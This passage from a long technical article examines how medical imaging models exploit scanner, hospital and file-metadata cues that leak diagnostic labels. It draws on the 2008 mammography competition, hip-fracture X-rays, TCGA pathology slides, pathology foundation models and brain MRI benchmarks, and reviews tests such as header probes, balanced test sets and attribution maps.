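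The result matters because a model trained to detect cancer receives the same 117 features. Suppose a certain brightness is twice as common in the first group as in the others. If a patient's image has this brightness, her chance of belonging to the first group rises from 15% to 26%. Because cancer is common in that group, her estimated chance of cancer rises from 6.9% to nearly 11%, even though the brightness has nothing to do with tumours. Training rewards a model for using the brightness, even if its developer has never looked at the patient numbers.

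Perlich and colleagues conclude that every entrant probably benefited from the leak to some extent and that all the reported scores were likely inflated. This conclusion is an inference, because the experiment shows only that the features clearly contained information about the group and that a model could have used it. It doesn't show that any particular entry did, or how much it gained. Scoring the cancer classifier separately within each group, as Zech and colleagues did for each hospital, would have given some idea of the leak's effect, but the 2008 report has no such scores.

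One detail in the report does suggest that models were using the source. In the second task, the first errors of models without the patient number were to rank the cancer patients from the small third group among the healthiest. This group's patient numbers lie just below those of the large cancer-free group, so the two groups may have come from the same source. A model that could identify this source from the image features would have learned that its patients are almost always healthy, and would have underestimated the risk of cancer in these 18 patients. But the report doesn't test this explanation, and their tumours may just have been hard to see.

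### What caused the pattern

The winners hypothesised that the organisers had combined data from different medical institutions, perhaps with different equipment, and that each range of patient numbers corresponded to one source. One source might be a preventive-care institution where few patients have cancer, and another a treatment centre where many do. The organisers later said that they had instead combined examples from different time periods to increase the number of positive cases. Both reports mention this explanation only in a footnote.

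These explanations overlap. A hospital may replace its machines between two periods, and Rosset and colleagues point out that the numbers a computer system generates to replace patients' real identifiers can carry information about when and where it recorded them. But the explanations differ on why cancer was concentrated in certain ranges of patient numbers. In the winners' account, prevalence already differed between the institutions, while in the organisers' account, they created at least some of the difference themselves by looking for extra cancers. The third group, with 18 cancers among 21 patients, fits the organisers' account better because it looks more like a batch that someone selected for its cancers than a hospital's normal intake, although these counts alone can't prove this. The cause also affects whether the patient number could ever be a legitimate feature, a question Rosset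 and colleagues consider less obvious than it seems.

The source-prediction experiment shows that images from different groups had different features. Differences in equipment, image processing, or patients' ages or breast density would each produce that result. Neither report identifies the machines or matches them to the ranges of patient numbers, so equipment is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. The case is much better evidence that a patient's source can leak the label than that scanners were responsible.

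Perlich's account became more definite over time. In the notes from her 2012 lecture, the pattern is still "probably" a consequence of using multiple databases. In a later podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, she states as fact that the data came from four locations and that each machine's calibration produced different grey levels, from which the model could infer the patient's location. The interview is unreliable on details. She describes the images as fMRI scans with 127 features, when they were X-rays with 117, and she remembers the patient number improving performance by "easily thirty percent", far more than the rise from 0.0834 to 0.0882.

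Her further claim that the model "had no clue what to do with the images" and had only worked out the location goes too far. The classifier without patient numbers scored 0.0834 on the first task. A rule based only on the source would have scored below 0.05, because it could not have distinguished a malignant region from the dozens of harmless ones in the same patient. The features must therefore have contained real information about tumours too, though the published results don't show how much of the score came from that information and how much from the source.

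## How models recover the scanner from the image itself

Hospital A's model would identify the advanced machine even if its developer deleted every header field that named it, because markings on the image and the pixel values also contain clues.

### Header fields and file names

A network that receives only pixel values has no access to the header or file name. These cause problems when a developer adds them to the inputs, or when preprocessing software handles files differently based on either one. File names are easy to overlook because they look arbitrary.

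The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tumour slides from more than 140 institutions, used to train many cancer models. Each sample's identifier includes a code for the place that supplied the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces the SPECTRA method, points out that each code stands for one combination of institution and cancer type. A hospital that supplied both breast and lung tumours therefore has two codes, and a model with access to a sample's code could identify the cancer type from the code alone.

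Label leakage is more of a concern with vision-language models, which take text as well as images, because a file name or caption included in the prompt can reveal the answer.

### Text and markings in the picture

Machines, technicians and publishers also add text and marks to the image itself. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such markings are in tests of medical vision-language models. It audited six collections of multiple-choice questions with images, separating the fields in the model's prompt from metadata that stay in the dataset's records. Automated screening of 13,940 images counted 5,645 instances of leftover text and 4,970 visible markings or overlays. The text revealed or nearly revealed the answer in only 65 high-risk cases.

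Wang and colleagues also removed arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 images, then asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by 3.55 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.75 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some other models often mentioned the markings in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, so mentioning a marking doesn't show that a model depends on it. The drops are hard to call cheating, because an arrow may be a proper part of the question, and a human would also find some images harder without one.

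A group of open models answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with all the material and 54.0% with the text alone, so the images mattered less to these scores than one might expect. For these tests, clues in the wording are probably a bigger problem than anything printed on the scans.

### Traces in the pixel values

Cropping can remove a marker at the edge of an X-ray, but the equipment also affects every pixel that shows the anatomy. Some of the grain in an X-ray comes from random variation in the number of photons that reach each pixel of the detector, which is typically the square root of the average count. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, and one that receives 2,500 varies by about 50, or 2%. A machine that uses a lower dose therefore tends to produce grainier images. The detector's electronics also add noise.

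Sharpness depends on the size of the detector's elements and, in CT, on the software filter that helps turn X-ray measurements into an image. A filter that sharpens edges also makes the image grainier. Contrast depends on the X-ray tube's voltage and each manufacturer's brightness curves. Framing depends on how technicians position the patient and how much of the body they include.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how tumour slides pick up further traces in the laboratory. Laboratories either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. They then apply two stains, hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. The colours depend on the formula of each stain and how long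 the laboratory applies it. Scanners also differ in calibration and resolution, and JPEG compression leaves faint block patterns when it discards fine detail.

Some of these differences are easy to see. In example images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one Dutch hospital looks much more purple than tissue of the same biological class from another.

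Resizing an image weakens some traces without removing them. Shrinking an image by averaging each block of four pixels halves random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. In the example above, the variation falls from 1% and 2% to 0.5% and 1%, so the second machine's images are still twice as grainy. Resizing barely changes broad differences in colour, contrast and framing.

Normalisation typically gives every image the same average brightness and the same spread of values, but it can leave differences in texture. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same average and spread as a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so normalisation adjusts both in the same way. Neighbouring pixels still differ in three of seven places in the first row and in all seven in the second. Howard and colleagues found that methods for standardising the stain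 in real slides reduced some differences between hospitals in average colour, but had little effect on differences in texture.

A network can also combine many weak traces. Suppose it measures the grain in small patches, and the average measurement differs between two scanners by only a tenth of the standard deviation across patches. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, one patch identifies the scanner with an AUC of only 0.53. Averaging over independent patches cancels much of the random variation, raising the AUC to 0.94 with 500 patches and 0.999 with 2,000. Real patches are not fully independent, so a network would gain less. But a scanner leaves its trace across the whole image, whereas an early tumour may occupy only a few patches, which helps explain why the scanner is often easier to recognise than the disease.

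### A source that can be decoded and a source that is used

A source is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the image or from features a model computes from it. A disease model uses the source if its prediction would change when the source's traces in the image change but the patient stays the same. Researchers often treat evidence that a source is decodable as evidence that a disease model uses it.

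A classifier trained at Hospital B could identify the scanner perfectly, but that information would not help a cancer model trained there, because the hospital assigns patients to scanners at random.

Being able to decode the source is still a useful warning. The 2008 competition winners tested whether they could predict the source, and found that deleting the patient number would not have been enough to hide it. Whether a model uses a decodable source depends on how strongly the source predicts the label in the training data and on what else the model can learn from.

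### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested both. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, with fractures in about 3% of the images. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and used a network trained on everyday photographs to convert it into 2,048 numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers.

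The scanner was the biggest source of variation between the images. The researchers tried to predict 20 variables from the images, each reduced to a yes-or-no question. These were fracture, five patient traits such as age and a recent fall, and 14 facts about hospital processes. They could predict all 20 to some extent. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself.

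The researchers tested the fracture classifier on selected groups of patients to find out whether it was using such information. They compared the 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set with similar numbers of X-rays without fractures. They first chose the X-rays without fractures at random, then chose them from patients who increasingly resembled the fracture patients.

| Comparison X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
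|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last score is 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than chance once patients with and without fractures were matched on their circumstances and on how the hospital handled their cases. An earlier version of the paper, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), reports that the classifier caught 153 of the 207 fractures in both the full test set and the fully matched one, using the same threshold. But it wrongly flagged 63% of the X-rays without fractures in the matched set, up from 26% in the full set, because the matched patients without fractures resembled those with fractures in so many other ways.

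This is strong evidence that the classifier was using something other than the fracture, but it does not show that the scanner was responsible, because the last comparison balanced many hospital variables together. The fall from 0.77 to 0.67 came from balancing patient variables alone. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a later paper on detecting shortcuts, describes the study as an example of "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy". This confuses recovering the scanner from the image with using the scanner to predict fracture. The image predicted the scanner perfectly, while all the hospital variables together predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

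The images could still have contained information about fractures despite the chance result. Adding the image features to the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, although adding them to the hospital variables alone did not help. A classifier given only the image may learn to recognise the circumstances of the scan, but if it already has the hospital variables, it can use the image for other information.

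Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip-fracture model, and its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients. This suggests that a model that detects fractures well can still do so on matched patients, although this test was less demanding because the dataset had fewer variables to match.

### Tumour slides from many hospitals

Howard and colleagues trained a network to recognise which institution had submitted a slide, using TCGA slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across cancer types. Patients also differ between institutions, so the researchers trained another network on clinical characteristics alone, and its average AUC was only 0.623. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the result. After the researchers standardised the slides' colours, the image network's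 average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer type.

An experiment with an artificial staining fault supports staining as a major cause. The researchers took slides from a single hospital and added the fault to slides in a target group of 23. When every target slide had the fault, a network identified the group perfectly, and even the most effective colour correction lowered its AUC only to 0.934.

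They then trained models to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, and tested each model in two ways. In the standard test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In the second test, each hospital's slides appeared in only one of the two. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average when the hospitals were separated, and models could no longer detect 20 of the 56 characteristics they had predicted in the standard test. The table shows some of the affected characteristics.

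| Prediction from the slide | AUC, hospitals shared | AUC, hospitals separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

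Accuracy fell much less for features that pathologists can see under a microscope. Separating the hospitals made no difference to predicting the grade of head and neck tumours, and very little to distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer. All these models could probably have recognised the hospital, but the hospital mattered most when the tumour's appearance revealed little about the feature being predicted.

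A drop in performance on this test is weaker evidence that a model uses the shortcut than Badgeley and colleagues' matching, because the model also faces unfamiliar stains and equipment. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that results for rare mutations can change greatly by chance, and that a real biological association may be lost if it exists at only one hospital. Their most direct evidence concerns ancestry in breast cancer. The University of Chicago was the only site where most samples came from patients of African ancestry. Models trained with Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry for patients there more often than models trained without them, as expected if they had learned to associate the hospital's slides with its patients. But this comparison covered only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

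### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on thousands of knee X-rays for an absurd task, predicting whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. NYU describes the networks' accuracy as high, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls it moderate. According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, the networks relied on differences such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful because the networks found others.

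Diet varies with age, sex, weight and region, and a knee X-ray may reveal something about each of these through the anatomy it shows or the clinic where it was taken. A network can therefore predict beer drinking without detecting any effect of beer on the knee. The study is a good reason not to infer a biological link from a successful prediction, but it is weak evidence of how much equipment affects a model that predicts a real knee disease.

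### Hospital signatures in current pathology models

Many newer cancer models start from a foundation model, a large image encoder like the one in the Newfoundland study, but trained on huge numbers of tissue images. Developers then train a small classifier on its outputs, called embeddings. Most foundation models learn by comparing images, without using diagnoses. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, explain that this training captures any differences in the data, including technical ones. A foundation model may therefore encode the hospital even if the hospital doesn't predict disease in the training data.

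de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small image patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five sources. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings identified the source more accurately than the type of cancer for every model. The comparison is a little unfair, because a patch may contain too little tissue to reveal the cancer type, while the stain covers all of it. The paper also doesn't mention keeping patches from the same slide together when splitting the data, and without this precaution both accuracies would be inflated.

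A later benchmark called PathoROB, which Kömen and colleagues developed, measures whether the embeddings place images together because of their biology or because of their hospital. For each image, it finds the most similar embeddings and counts two kinds of neighbour. One kind has the same biological class but comes from another hospital, and the other has a different class but comes from the same hospital. The robustness index is

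robustness index = same class, other hospital / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

With 60 neighbours of the first kind and 40 of the second, the index is 0.6. A value below 0.5 means the hospital matters more than the biology. The table combines de Jong and colleagues' accuracies with the index values that the SPECTRA paper reports for the original models.

| Foundation model | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, source | Robustness index |
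|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.757 |
| H-optimus-0 | 76.7% | 94.8% | 0.800 |
| Virchow | 72.7% | 93.2% | 0.815 |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 0.861 |

The source is almost equally easy to decode from all five models, but its influence on which images they represent as similar varies widely. The source can be decoded slightly more accurately from Virchow2 than from Virchow, yet Virchow2 has a higher robustness index. Decoding accuracy alone would therefore be a poor way to choose between them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested.

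The SPECTRA paper reports that further training raised the index of every model tested, to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and 0.909 for Virchow2. These values are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep.

Comparisons between hospitals can't separate the effects of equipment, staining and patients. The same paper reports an experiment that isolates the effect of scanning, using pieces of tissue that were each digitised by seven scanners. The researchers gave each original model an image from one scanner and asked it to pick out the same spot among 256 images from another. Depending on the model, it chose wrongly 2% to 25% of the time. Since the tissue and stain were identical, only the scanning could have caused these errors. With different stains the error rate was 17% to 44%, although part of this increase arose because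 the stained slices were adjacent rather than identical.

#### Evidence that the signatures affect predictions

De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. The neighbours with the wrong cancer type directly cause these errors. The analysis used two cancer types with five sources each, so if the source had no influence, about a fifth of those neighbours would come from the same source as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This shows that the source contributes to the errors, but not how many of them would disappear without it.

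Kömen and colleagues found that less robust embeddings can lead to serious diagnostic errors in models built on them. A trade-press article, analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, describes a case where a model classified clearly malignant tissue as healthy. The sample came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples, so the model had learned to associate that hospital's signature with healthy tissue.

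It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the foundation model, because hospitals' images do differ and a developer could in principle train the final classifier to ignore the differences. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this can be done without bias, because patients also differ between hospitals, so the parts of an embedding that describe the hospital probably overlap with the parts that describe the disease. They state this as a belief and did not test it directly.

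Other recent results are more encouraging. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic image changes and found them consistently more robust than older networks, although the largest models were not clearly better than mid-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled staining and scanning. Several, including Virchow, performed well despite this variation, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

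These findings are compatible with de Jong and colleagues' result, which decoded the source from Virchow's embeddings with 93% accuracy, because a classifier can ignore a visible difference in staining if it doesn't help predict the label during training. Good performance under varied stains is therefore only limited reassurance for a developer whose cancer cases come mostly from one hospital, since the stain would help predict the label in that developer's training data.

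## Tests that reveal the leak

A developer can count the cancer cases from each source to see whether most come from one, as in the table for hospital A's two scanners. This test needs only the labels and a record of each scan's source. A large difference in prevalence between sources is a warning sign.

CMMD, the Chinese mammography collection, would have failed this test. Its patient identifiers begin with D1 or D2, depending on which of the collection's two parts the patient is in. In D1, 563 of 1,107 breasts (51%) were malignant, compared with 753 of 765 (98%) in D2. Toufah and colleagues calculated that ranking the breasts by this prefix alone gives an AUC of 0.7753. CMMD's creators described the two parts when they published the data, so any user could have tabulated malignancy by part.

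A popular collection of brain MRI scans on the data-sharing website Kaggle has a similar problem. Its curator combined three older datasets, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) traced the images back to these datasets. Br35H supplied 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour, but only 96 of the 1,200 with one. By these counts, a rule that labels every Br35H image tumour-free and every other image as having a tumour would be right for 98% of the tumour-free images and 92% of the tumour images. The counts are approximate because Asare matched images using short codes computed from their appearance, and different brain slices can have similar codes.

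A table can only include sources that someone recorded or can reconstruct. Asare could not match 636 of the 1,600 test images to any of the three datasets. Even when prevalence differs between sources, it takes a separate test to show that a model could recognise the source from the image.

### Probes that see no anatomy

A header-only probe is a simple classifier that receives properties of the file, such as the image's width, and nothing about the patient's body. If it predicts the label, something about how people collected or prepared the files reveals the label. The probe can work even when nobody recorded each file's source, because files from different sources often differ in size or format.

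Toufah and colleagues ran probes of this kind on six public mammography datasets. All three researchers work for Qanary, which develops mammography screening software, and two are inventors on a pending patent application for checking input data. They therefore have a commercial interest in such checks, though they have released their code and tables.

Before testing CMMD, the researchers wrote down that they would stop and investigate any dataset on which a probe's AUC exceeded 0.60. One probe received only the image dimensions. Another received four measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, after the software had resized every image to the same dimensions. The researchers left the classifier at its default settings so that nobody could accuse them of tuning it to make datasets fail. They also tested age, but decided in advance never to stop a study because of it, since older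 patients really are more likely to have cancer. Age had an AUC of 0.68 in CMMD.

The threshold is a practical choice, not a statistical test. For probes that scored near 0.50, the standard deviation across random splits was at most 0.022, so a score of 0.60 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Dataset | Input to the probe | AUC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | Image dimensions | 1.0000 | Fail |
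| KAU-BCMD, public copy | Image dimensions | 0.979 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, public copy, resized | Texture | 0.847 | Fail |
| CMMD, both parts | Image dimensions | 0.5000 | Pass |
| CMMD, both parts | Texture | 0.6275 | Fail |
| CMMD, both parts | D1 or D2 prefix | 0.7753 | Fail |
| CMMD, D1 only | Texture | 0.5810 | Pass |
| CMMD, D1 only | Patient serial number | 0.9926 | Fail |
| CBIS-DDSM | Image dimensions | 0.654 | Fail |
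| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Image dimensions | 0.573 | Pass |
| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 | Pass |
| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | Whole-image statistics | 0.507 | Pass |

KAU-BCMD comes from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, and its labels are radiologists' assessments of how suspicious each mammogram looks. In the local copy, the 1,865 normal images came in three sizes, and none of the 126 suspicious images had any of those sizes. Some suspicious images had different dimensions in the public copy, but the two classes still had no size in common. The probe on the public copy scored below 1.0 only because it misranked one patient's four images, which had an unusual width, whenever that width was absent from the training data.

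The researchers suggest that someone exported or cropped the two classes separately, although they did not see how the files were made. The file names support this explanation, because they appear to show that 21 patients in the public copy have both normal and suspicious images. The classes share no image size, so these patients' normal and suspicious images must differ in size, which is hard to explain by the choice of scanner. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels didn't solve the problem, because texture still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.847.

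Every image in CMMD has the same dimensions, so the first probe could do no better than chance. The texture probe scored 0.6275, which led the researchers to the difference between D1 and D2. They continued with D1 alone, which passed both planned probes. Later they tried the serial number in the patient identifier, and it predicted malignancy almost perfectly. Across successive tenths of D1, ordered by serial number, the share of malignant breasts was 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%.

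A model trained on the images could exploit this ordering only if their appearance also changes along the sequence, perhaps because the hospital acquired them at different times. Toufah and colleagues did not test this. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a passed probe, because D1 had passed both planned probes. The researchers ran only one probe each on INbreast and VinDr-Mammo, and both passed.

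#### Choices made after seeing results

Toufah and colleagues disclose that they made several choices after seeing results. They ran the first KAU-BCMD probe as an unplanned check and wrote the procedure because of its result. They added the prefix and serial-number probes after the problems in CMMD began to appear. Their written plan was internal and not publicly registered, and they tested only three of the five further datasets it named.

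These choices matter most for CBIS-DDSM. On its official training and test splits, its two parts scored 0.588 and 0.563, both below the threshold, although the second score rests on only 37 test images. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to judge the dataset by its average over 20 random splits, and both parts failed. Every random split exceeded 0.60, so the failure was not due to one lucky split. But CBIS-DDSM consists of digitised films cropped to the breast, so an image's dimensions may partly reflect breast size, which makes this a weak example of leakage.

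The KAU-BCMD result is much stronger, because the dataset would fail at every threshold the researchers considered, up to 0.75. The study did not measure how much a leak would raise a trained network's score.

### File headers and brain tumours

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a header-only probe on the official training images of the brain MRI collection that Asare studied. Its inputs were image dimensions, file size, colour format and JPEG compression settings. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tumour images and its accuracy on tumour-free images, for which guessing gives 0.5.

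The probe scored 0.959. The best of the nine neural networks that the researchers trained on the images scored 0.989 on this task, and two widely used ones, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, scored 0.967 and 0.965. The probe's score is close to the 0.95 that the Br35H rule would achieve by Asare's counts, which suggests that the headers predicted tumours mainly by revealing the source.

This does not mean that the networks used the source. They received only the resized pixels, not the headers. Vangala and colleagues say the probe therefore measures how much non-anatomical signal is available, not how a network exploits it. A network could have reached 0.967 by using traces that the source left in the pixels, or by recognising tumours. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, so a high score on it is poor evidence for either.

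A probe's score seems to be a lower bound on leakage, as Toufah and colleagues describe it, rather than an upper bound on the available signal, as Vangala and colleagues call it. When Vangala and colleagues added a few overall brightness statistics, which they also count as non-anatomical, their probe's score rose to 0.966. On the harder task of telling three tumour types and tumour-free images apart, it rose from 0.652 to 0.830. The headers evidently lacked some of the information about the source that the pixels contain.

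#### Why removing duplicates did not help

Another fault in the official test set was that 460 of its 1,600 images had a near-identical copy in the training set. When Vangala and colleagues removed those images, the networks' balanced accuracy on the four-way task rose by 0.009 on average, and the best network stayed at 0.950. One would expect duplicates to inflate the scores, but the networks may not have memorised individual images, or the duplicates may have been no easier than the rest.

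Removing duplicates leaves source and diagnosis linked, because the remaining tumour-free images still come mostly from Br35H. The stable score therefore does not show that the benchmark is sound.

Asare cleaned a slightly different release of the collection more strictly, also removing test images from patients known to be in the training set. Accuracy then fell by 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Part of this fall probably came from the changed mix of sources, because the cleaning removed at least 296 of the 305 images matched to Figshare, which all six of Asare's networks had classified with over 98% accuracy.

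Vangala and colleagues also ran the header probe on a collection of children's chest X-rays, which they had included as a duplicate-free comparison. It scored 0.992 when they trained and tested it on different parts of the training set, but 0.496 on the official test set. The training files contained a cue to the label that the test files lacked. Running the probe only on the official split would have missed this shortcut, which a network could still learn, so both versions are worth running.

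### Predicting the source within one class

A developer can test whether the images reveal their source by training a classifier to predict it. A score clearly better than guessing is a warning sign of leakage. The 2008 competition winners ran this test on non-malignant regions only, so that the classifier could not infer the source from the disease.

Asare did this with 860 tumour images, 614 from Figshare and 246 from SARTAJ. Always guessing Figshare would be right 71.4% of the time. A classifier that used the trained networks' internal features was right 82.3% to 86.4% of the time. Guessing from tumour type alone would not have beaten 71.4%, because Figshare was the more common source for each of the three types.

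The test does not show whether a disease model uses the source. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with sex instead of scanners in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one training set, 99.5% of patients with fluid were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. In another, the sexes were balanced.

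For one type of network, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features almost as well after balanced training (AUC 0.909) as after skewed training (0.924). Yet the network trained on skewed data did much worse on its worst combination of sex and diagnosis. For a second type of network, the AUC was 0.877 after skewed training and 0.758 after balanced training, so how well sex can be predicted from the features can be related to how well the network does on its worst group.

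### Balancing the test set

A developer can also test the disease model on patients chosen so that the source no longer predicts the label. At hospital A, the developer could keep all the patients with cancer from each scanner and an equal number without it. That leaves 90 patients with cancer and 90 without from the advanced scanner, and 10 of each from the standard one. On these patients, the scanner alone has an AUC of 0.50. The AUC of the model that combines the shadow with the scanner falls from 0.94 to 0.68, while that of a model that uses only the shadow stays at 0.73. A similar drop revealed the leak in the hip-fracture classifier.

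Scoring each combination of source and diagnosis separately can also reveal the problem. Asare's published rates allow a rough version of this test for one network, EfficientNetV2-M. It classified all 400 tumour-free images correctly, so its 38 errors on Br35H images must all have been among the 96 with tumours. Its error rate on those 96 images was therefore 40%, compared with 3% on tumour images from other sources.

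A network that had learned to associate Br35H with healthy brains would make errors there, but this can't explain all 38 errors. The network called only about 23 tumour images tumour-free in the entire test set, so at least 15 of the errors confused one type of tumour with another. Some images may also have the wrong source or label.

Balancing works only for variables that someone recorded, and the rare combinations may contain very few patients. Hospital A, for example, scanned only ten patients with cancer on the standard scanner. When all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, a balanced test set is impossible.

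A drop can also exaggerate the problem. The healthy patients on hospital A's advanced scanner are there because a doctor was worried about them, so their lungs probably look more like those of cancer patients. They would be harder to classify than the average healthy patient, even for a model that used only anatomy.

### Testing at other hospitals

A developer can test the model on a separately collected dataset or, as Howard and colleagues did, on data from hospitals kept out of training. In either case, a score well below the internal test score is a warning sign of leakage.

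But a leaking model can pass an external test. Suppose hospital C has the same two types of scanner as hospital A, and its doctors also send patients they suspect of having cancer to the advanced one. The model's AUC would be 0.94 at both hospitals, because the scanner predicts cancer equally well at both. This could easily happen, since doctors at different hospitals often have the same reasons for choosing a better machine. An external test can expose a shortcut only where the link between source and disease is weaker or different, so the developer should first make a table of outcomes by source for the new hospital.

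A low external score, however, does not prove that a model has a shortcut. The model that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.73 at hospital A. If hospital D's older machines show the shadow in 45% of patients with cancer instead of 60%, while false shadows remain at 15%, the AUC falls to 0.65, which is almost the same as the leaking model's 0.66 at hospital B. The remedy is better images for the shadow model and different training data for the leaking one.

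External test data sometimes overlap with the training data. Vangala and colleagues found that the brain MRI collection contained 82.9% of SARTAJ, so a study that trained on the collection and tested on SARTAJ would mostly be testing on its training images. Asare planned an external test on BDNeuro-MRI, which its publishers describe as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 71.8% of its images were near-duplicates of images in the Kaggle collection.

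On the 1,675 images that were not copies, the six networks' accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 17.8 percentage points. All six had learned from the same images, with the same link between source and diagnosis, so the size of the fall depends on the network as well as the leak. The 0.3-point fall is only limited reassurance, because a dataset with so many copies may have taken its other images from the same public sources too.

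After Vangala and colleagues removed the overlapping images from SARTAJ, 559 remained. The networks' average balanced accuracy on these was only 0.030 lower than on the official test set, and ResNet-18 scored higher. This suggests the networks had learned more than the source, since a rule linking Br35H to healthy brains would be little use within SARTAJ. SARTAJ could have a similar fault, but they report no header probe for it.

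### Changing only the suspected cue

A more direct test is to change the suspected cue while keeping the patient the same, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink and DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers. A change in the model's prediction suggests that it relies on the cue. If someone could give a scan from hospital A's advanced machine the grain and contrast of a scan from the standard machine, the estimated chance of cancer for a patient with the shadow would fall from 80% to 4.7%, even though the lungs had not changed.

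To test for a leak by editing an image, the developer has to know which cue to change and be able to change it without altering the anatomy. This is easy for a metal marker but difficult for scanner noise. Scanning the same tissue on two machines avoids the editing, but few hospitals would scan a patient twice just to test a model.

Asare used a cruder intervention, blacking out parts of the brain images. Removing the background lowered the networks' accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. With only the background left, their accuracy was 25.8% to 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers trained specifically on background images reached 84.1% to 88.5%, so the background did contain useful information, but the main networks didn't depend on it much.

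This makes it unlikely that they relied on text or borders outside the brain. It doesn't rule out a source shortcut, because the scanner also affects the pixels inside the brain. The background images may also contain some anatomical information, since the blacked-out area still shows the outline of the brain.

### Maps of where the model looks

An attribution map colours each area of an image by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. Developers often use these maps to look for shortcuts, and a bright spot on a hospital's logo would be a clear warning. A scanner's grain is much harder to spot this way because it covers the whole image, including the tumour.

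Asare compared several kinds of importance map with experts' outlines of the tumours in 165 images. Even for the best combination of network and map, the brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 25.5% of the images. For three networks, the maps placed 33% to 42% of the importance in the outer tenth of the image. Blacking out the background had lowered these networks' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the maps don't establish that the networks relied on it.

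Vangala and colleagues found that about 28% of the importance in their maps lay outside the brain, and took this as a sign that the network was using traces of the source. They may be right, since their networks were different from Asare's, but Asare's results show that a map is weak evidence without an intervention to support it.

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, uses the maps more systematically by comparing three networks. The first is the network under examination. The second predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third predicts the disease, but is trained on data balanced so that the attribute is of little use. For each network, OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images.

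Some regions matter for the disease whether or not the model uses a shortcut, so OSCAR first uses the balanced network's ranks to predict the ranks in the other two. It then calculates

partial correlation = correlation(e₁, e₂)

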